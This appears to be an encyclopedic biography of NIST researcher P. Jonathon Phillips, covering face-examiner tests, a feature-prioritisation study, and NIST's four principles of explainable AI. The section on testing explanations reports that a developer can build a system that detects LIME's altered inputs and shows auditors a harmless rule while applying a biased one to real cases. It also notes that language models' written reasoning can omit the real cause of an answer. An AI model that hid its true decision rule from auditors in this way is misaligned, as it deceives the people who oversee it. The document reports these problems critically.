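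The larger test appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. AFCEA calls it the first black-box test of facial examiners, meaning one in which examiners use their own equipment and methods and researchers score only the conclusions. Such a test is realistic, but it cannot show how much of an examiner's performance comes from skill at comparing faces and how much from the tools. Amy Yates and Hahn, both at NIST, were co-authors. The participants included examiners, less specialised facial reviewers, super-recognizers, fingerprint examiners and students. They all judged the same 20 pairs of face images, 12 showing one person and 8 showing two, on a seven-point scale. The researchers also ran four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs.

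Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Examiners did best as a group, and the most advanced algorithms were as accurate as the best humans, according to UNSW (2018). Untrained participants scored about 0.67. But individuals in every group ranged from near guesswork to a perfect score. David White, one of the researchers, who worked at UNSW in Australia, considered this variation a problem because a single examiner commonly presents the conclusion in court.

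Some of that spread must arise because the test is short. It has 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, so the AUC is computed from 96 comparisons. Someone who rates one different-person pair as more alike than all 12 same-person pairs loses 12 of those comparisons, which lowers their AUC from 1 to 0.875 even if they make no other mistakes. A 20-pair test can show that examiners outperform students as a group, but it is too short to certify an individual examiner.

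The most useful finding, reported in Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate*, was that an examiner paired with an algorithm was more accurate than two examiners together or the best algorithm alone. Averaging two judgements helps most when their errors differ, which is more likely with a person and a program than with two people who have the same training. The judgements must also be independent, because an examiner who sees the algorithm's score first might repeat its error. Phillips had been pursuing the idea for more than a decade. The online bibliography *P. Jonathon Phillips* lists papers on combining humans and algorithms from 2006 and 2007.

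The algorithm half of the 2018 test did not meet Phillips's own standard for an independent evaluation, which rules out formal ties between tester and developer. Three of the four algorithms came from papers co-written by Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher who had long worked with Phillips on recognition from video. Two of Chellappa's co-developers, Rajeev Ranjan and Swami Sankaranarayanan, were also authors of the study. These ties do not make the result wrong, and later commercial systems have done even better on the same 20 pairs, but the test differed from the sequestered ones NIST ran for vendors.

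Later studies compared the two kinds of expert. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole rating scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognizers' answers clustered at the high-confidence ends. For a court, the examiners' caution may matter as much as their accuracy. It is less clear which group is more accurate. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports scores of 97% for super-recognizers and 90% for examiners on one demanding test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only seven super-recognizers took part, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

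In *Who Is That?* (2023), Yates, Cavazos and colleagues concluded that examiners' advantage did not carry over completely to faces of another race or to disguised faces. Masks seem to be less of a problem. In *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification*, 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people on 20 pairs of faces in which one face was masked, and the teams made the fewest errors.

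### The cross-race tests of 2023 and 2024

The 2018 test could not address race, since 18 of its 20 pairs showed White faces and the other two showed East Asian faces. Jeckeln, Phillips, O'Toole and their colleagues therefore built a harder test with Black and White faces. They started with Notre Dame's collection, which had 2,411 White people but only 117 Black people. They used ArcFace, an open-source algorithm from 2019, to pick out look-alike strangers and dissimilar pictures of the same person, which left 83 pairs. They then kept the 20 pairs that an initial group of 37 participants found hardest, 10 for each race.

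In all, 105 untrained people took the test, 54 of them Black and 51 White. Their median AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the race of the participant and of the faces. Two commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, made no errors.

The selection of pairs favored the commercial systems. The 37 people whose mistakes determined the final pairs were also among the 105, which lowered the human scores. ArcFace scored only 0.20 on Black faces and 0.12 on White faces, far worse than guessing, because the researchers had chosen pairs it got wrong. They had not chosen pairs based on the commercial systems' errors. But the same participants also scored only 0.60 on the 2018 pairs, where the commercial systems were perfect too, so the systems' lead is real even if the selection inflated it.

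The test provides much less evidence about fairness. The researchers chose pairs that were about equally hard for both groups of participants, so the even human scores are no evidence that people lack an other-race effect. Ten correct answers per race also do not prove that a system treats the races equally, because a system that gets a tenth of such pairs wrong would still have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. Another open-source algorithm scored 1.00 on the White pairs and 0.72 on the Black pairs. Jeckeln and colleagues warn that their results do not show that face recognition is now racially equitable, and that frontal portraits are easier than pictures from the street.

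Large tests are better at finding rare errors. In 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST found differences by race in nearly all of the 189 algorithms they tested, although which groups were at a disadvantage varied by algorithm. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences remained in the latest results from the agency's continuing evaluation.

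Jeckeln and colleagues meant their 20 pairs as a step towards a black-box test of examiners on faces of different races. Phillips and others continued that work in a 2024 conference paper, *Designing Cross-Race Tests for Forensic Facial Examiners, Super-recognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*.

### Which features examiners use

Hahn (2026), *Facial Recognition Experts Can Identify You by … Your Ears?*, is a NIST blog post from October 2026 about how experts identify faces. Phillips is the second of four authors on the study behind it, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026), *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*. Professional guidelines tell examiners to compare the whole face, feature by feature. The team wanted to know which features specialists would choose if they could not compare them all.

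Twenty-seven specialists from federal agencies each completed 24 trials. In each trial, they saw pictures of two similar-looking strangers and a third picture, completely covered, of one of the two. Some participants chose which of nine features to uncover, such as the ears, nose or chin. The others could only uncover features in a fixed order. Participants earned 100 points for a correct answer and lost 200 for a wrong one. Uncovering the first feature carried no penalty, but they lost 30 points for each further one.

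Specialists often answered correctly after seeing one or two features. They strongly preferred the ears, but chose other features when the two strangers' ears looked alike. Average accuracy was above 90%, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 张 (2026), *面部专家为何认人先看耳朵*. According to the same report, ears and foreheads led to the most accurate decisions, although specialists seldom chose the forehead first, and necks and chins helped little.

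The scoring rules partly explain why the specialists stopped so early. A right answer was worth 300 points more than a wrong one, so giving up 30 points to see another feature made sense only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Someone already 90% sure could not gain by continuing. The experiment shows that specialists can manage with little information, but not that an examiner in a criminal case should stop at the ears. Hahn and colleagues also left out pairs in which at least half of the raters could not see one of the features. Surveillance footage may not show every feature, and hair or a hat may hide the ears altogether.

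## Explainable AI at NIST, awards and present post

A forensic examiner who testifies in court has to explain how they reached their conclusion. Phillips's 2018 study found that examiners did best when paired with an algorithm, but an examiner who relied on one would also have to explain its contribution. Phillips and his NIST colleague Mark Przybocki start from this problem in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020). Explainable AI means AI systems that give evidence or reasons for their outputs or processes.

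Researchers had spent more than 25 years measuring the accuracy of face recognition algorithms, often in tests that Phillips organised, but they had no measure of whether an algorithm's explanation was right. Phillips and Przybocki proposed four principles for explanations and found no significant work on any of them in the biometrics literature.

They expected the right explanation to depend on who wanted it and how soon. A police officer dealing with a crime in progress needs only brief support for a match, while a detective needs enough to justify an arrest. A jury may need a plain account of how well the system performs in similar cases. A convicted person preparing an appeal may want every detail.

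The existing techniques were poorly suited to faces. One popular method, Grad-CAM, colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to its classification, such as the area around the dog in a picture labelled "dog". Phillips and Przybocki considered such maps too coarse for comparing faces, and the viewer still has to work out what a highlighted patch means. Ideally, a system would write a report to the standard that examiners follow. That was beyond the technology of 2020, but they thought it might be possible to build a system that helped an examiner write one.

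They also warned that people might reject a correct explanation. People misjudge which features they use to recognise a face, so a true account of how an algorithm reached its decision can seem wrong to them. As one remedy, they suggested training specialists who could interpret a system and explain it to everyone else.

### From draft to final report

On 18 August 2020 NIST published a draft that extended the principles from biometrics to AI in general. Phillips wrote it with Przybocki, Carina Hahn, Peter Fontana and David Broniatowski. Amy Yates and Kristen Greene joined them for the final version. The team included a social scientist (Hahn), a computer scientist (Fontana) and a mathematician (Yates). Phillips had used a similar mix of disciplines to compare people with algorithms.

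In NIST's announcement, Phillips said that an explanation good enough for an engineer might not work for someone with another background. In his *Star Trek* example, a doctor using AI for a diagnosis may need only the technical reasons, as the logical Spock would give them. The patient may prefer Captain Kirk's version, with less technical detail and more about what the treatment means for his life. Phillips also said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are".

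NIST lists 54 sets of public comments, from companies, trade associations, research groups and individuals. In January 2021 it held a three-day online workshop, which 563 people attended. Phillips presented the draft as project lead, according to NIST's summary. Participants repeatedly discussed who an explanation is for. One of the three panels covered risk management. In the smaller discussion sessions, participants warned that explanations carry their own risks, including to privacy and security.

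The final report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, appeared that September with several changes:

- The draft had called for evidence or reasons for "all outputs". The final version accepts reasons for outputs, processes or both, so a general description of how a system works can now count as an explanation.
- Explanations no longer have to be understandable to "individual users", only to the people they are intended for.
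- The authors now acknowledge that some AI systems may not need explanations.
- The definition of an output now covers actions, such as those of a self-driving car, as well as answers to queries.
- A new section covers risks, including the danger that several explanations taken together could expose trade secrets.

The authors also replaced the draft's five categories of explanation with a scheme based on purpose and style, but the abstract still refers to the five categories.

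### The four principles applied to a face match

Suppose an examiner is comparing a face from a shop's security camera with a passport photograph, and a face-matching system gives the pair a high similarity score. The four principles would apply as follows:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process. It might highlight the ears and jaw as the main reasons for the score. This principle alone does not require the evidence to be correct or even intelligible.
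2. Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanation. The examiner may want to know which details of the ears agree. A jury may need to know how often the system makes mistakes on pictures of that quality.
3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works. If the score really came from similar glasses, highlighting the ears breaks this principle, even if both pictures do show the same man.
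4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output. If it was built for frontal faces and the camera caught a profile, it should return a warning instead of a score. It should do the same if the face is too blurred.

The second and third principles can conflict. A complete account of a neural network's calculations would be accurate but useless to a jury, while a one-line summary would omit most of the process. Phillips and colleagues say the right balance depends on the situation. Their example is a tornado warning, which includes almost nothing about why forecasters issued it but gets people to act quickly.

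Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the answer is right. An accurate explanation is valuable even when the match is wrong, because an examiner who learns that the score came from the glasses can discount the score. The examiner could be persuaded to accept the match if the explanation were inaccurate.

Language models that write out their reasoning raise the same problem, because the written reasoning can leave out the real cause of the answer.

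### Whether the principles can be tested

Phillips was known for his tests, but the draft did not contain one. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, asked whether the draft would help people judge if their system was explainable, or whether it was "simply articulating some of the information in the field".

The final report covers how researchers evaluate explanations. To test whether an explanation is meaningful, they can ask people to predict the system's output on a new input, or to say how the output would change if the input changed. In the face-matching example, examiners who understood the system should predict which new pairs would score highly. Researchers can also measure whether people work faster or more accurately with the explanation than without it. More information does not always help. In one study that Phillips and colleagues cite, people predicted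 a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overloaded them.

One way to test an explanation's accuracy is to delete the pixels it marks as most important and measure how far the system's score falls. If blanking out the ears leaves the score unchanged, the ears were not the reason for it. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because the system was not trained on faces with blank patches, and the patch alone could lower the score. Some researchers therefore retrain the system on pictures without those pixels before they measure the effect.

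A dishonest developer can also defeat some explanation tools. One common tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Researchers have shown that a developer can build a system that applies a biased rule to real cases but detects the altered copies and applies a harmless rule to them, so LIME's explanation reflects the harmless rule.

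Phillips and colleagues found so little research on knowledge limits that they did not discuss how to evaluate them. They set no pass mark for any of the four principles, which they describe as a roadmap for future measurement. Microsoft (2020) had argued that universal metrics were impractical because audiences and situations vary so much, which is a good reason not to set a pass mark. But without one, Haga and Vickers's objection largely stands, since an agency could use the report to decide what to ask a supplier but not to certify a system.

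Explanations are also harder to evaluate than face matches. The FERET team knew who was in every photograph, so it could mark each answer right or wrong. Nobody has comparable reference answers for why a neural network gave two faces a high similarity score.

### People as a baseline

In one section of the report, Phillips and colleagues examine whether people meet the four principles when they explain their own decisions. They conclude that people do so only to a limited extent and that their explanations are "largely unreliable".

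People can explain their decisions, but doing so may make those decisions worse. For example, they are usually poor at judging directly whether someone is lying, and do better when a task draws out the judgement indirectly. Experts also often fail to make their explanations clear. A review of forensic evidence found that most of the ways scientists present it to juries are misleading or easily misunderstood.

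People appear to do worst on explanation accuracy. In studies of "choice blindness", they gave reasons for choices they had never made. They are also inaccurate about which facial features they use to identify someone. People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They are bad at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts better than chance whether it is right.

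Several commenters doubted the value of this comparison. Haga and Vickers suggested cutting it because it offered no way to measure the difference between people and machines, dwelt on human weaknesses, and mixed studies of novices and experts. If NIST kept it, they wanted a comparison with people who explain things for a living, such as teachers and journalists. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, worried that readers would take human performance as an acceptable standard for AI, but Microsoft found the comparison informative.

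The authors kept the section, noting that people disagree about whether machines should meet a higher standard than humans. The complaint about mixed evidence is fair, because choice blindness experiments, some of them on the taste of jam, reveal little about an examiner who writes out a comparison feature by feature. But comparing machines with humans guards against assuming that a human decision is explainable simply because the person can give a fluent reason for it. Phillips had reason to take this seriously, since participants in his own research had reported using the face when they were relying on the body.

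### Other objections to the report

The sharpest technical criticism came from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who called the draft "seriously problematic in many ways" because it assumed an opaque model that needs a separate tool to explain it (Rudin, 2020). Rudin argued that developers should start with a model people can understand directly, such as a small decision tree. An after-the-fact explanation only approximates the original model and may depend on different variables.

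Rudin also objected that the draft misreported her as rejecting neural networks for high-stakes decisions, when she in fact recommended interpretable neural networks for images. The final report corrects this, in part with wording she supplied, and adds more recent work on interpretable models. It presents both sides of the dispute over whether using such models means losing accuracy, but does not adopt her view that they should be the default. Her case is harder to apply to face matching than to loan decisions, because a small decision tree cannot compare photographs. Rudin drew much the same distinction, and said that interpretable neural networks could handle images without losing accuracy.

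Google (2020) objected to what it saw as an assumption that every system should meet all four principles. Few people need to know why an app recommended a film they can ignore. A faithful account of how the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 produced one answer would be incomprehensible. The final report largely accepts this criticism. It concedes that some systems need no explanation and allows explanations of the process as a whole.

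Commenters disagreed most about knowledge limits. The Future of Life Institute called it perhaps the most important of the four principles. Hadjimichael (2020), in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, argued that it was a rule about using a system, not a property of an explanation, and might be impossible to follow. A program trained only to tell bird species apart has no category for "not a bird", so it will assign a bird species to any picture. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology policy think tank, added that only the organisation using a system can know what would cause harm in its field.

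The principle remains workable despite these difficulties. A separate check can reject profiles and blurred images before a face-matching system compares faces. The check catches only the problems its designers thought of, so the organisation using the system still has to watch for others.

A broader objection was that explanations may not increase trust, which the authors give as a main reason for wanting them. Hadjimichael asked for evidence and noted that millions of people trust route planners that explain nothing. The Center for Data Innovation cited an experiment in which 327 people used systems for detecting offensive tweets. People trusted the more accurate systems more, but adding any explanation to a highly accurate system reduced their trust. The final report still says only that a failure to explain "can affect" trust. Haga and Vickers suggested the better goal of helping people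 trust a system as much as its performance deserves, which means an explanation should sometimes make an examiner trust a match less.

The bluntest comment came from Robert Hoffman of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. In a short email, *NIST Draft on Explainability*, Hoffman (2020) called each of the four principles "a myth" but did not explain why.

### Fellowships, awards and present post

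Phillips became a fellow of the International Association for Pattern Recognition in 2008, of the engineering association IEEE in 2010, and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2023. His staff profile at NIST attributes his principal prizes to his work on competitions and its influence on computer vision and biometrics:

| Year | Award |
|---|---|
| 2003 and 2020 | Department of Commerce Gold Medals |
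| 2004 | Office of the Secretary of Defense Medal for Exceptional Civilian Service |
| 2008 | Department of Commerce Bronze Medal |
| 2011 | FBI award for outstanding scientific achievement |
| 2013 | IEEE Computer Society Mark Everingham Prize (first year awarded) |
| 2018 | IEEE Biometrics Council Leadership Award |
| 2021 | FedID Career Achievement Award |
| 2022 | NIST Distinguished Career Award |

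The citation for the last of these, published by NIST (2022), covers the longest span of his work, from the first FERET tests to the studies of human examiners. It credits him with pioneering "evidence-based decision making" in the field. His statistical work on how lighting, pose and other factors affect recognition won a best paper award and two best-reviewed paper awards. Neither the citation nor the career summary on his staff profile mentions explainable AI.

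According to NIST's notice of the FedID award, Phillips sat on a White House subcommittee on biometrics from 2002 to 2012 and was an associate editor of two IEEE journals.

Phillips's latest documented post is electronic engineer in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, according to his staff profile, which was updated on 6 August 2024. The profile does not name a division, but the 2021 report listed him in the Information Access Division and the 2022 award notice in the Technology Test and Evaluation Division. He is an author of the 2026 study of which facial features specialists use, but papers can appear after an author has left, so it is unclear whether he has moved or retired since August 2024.
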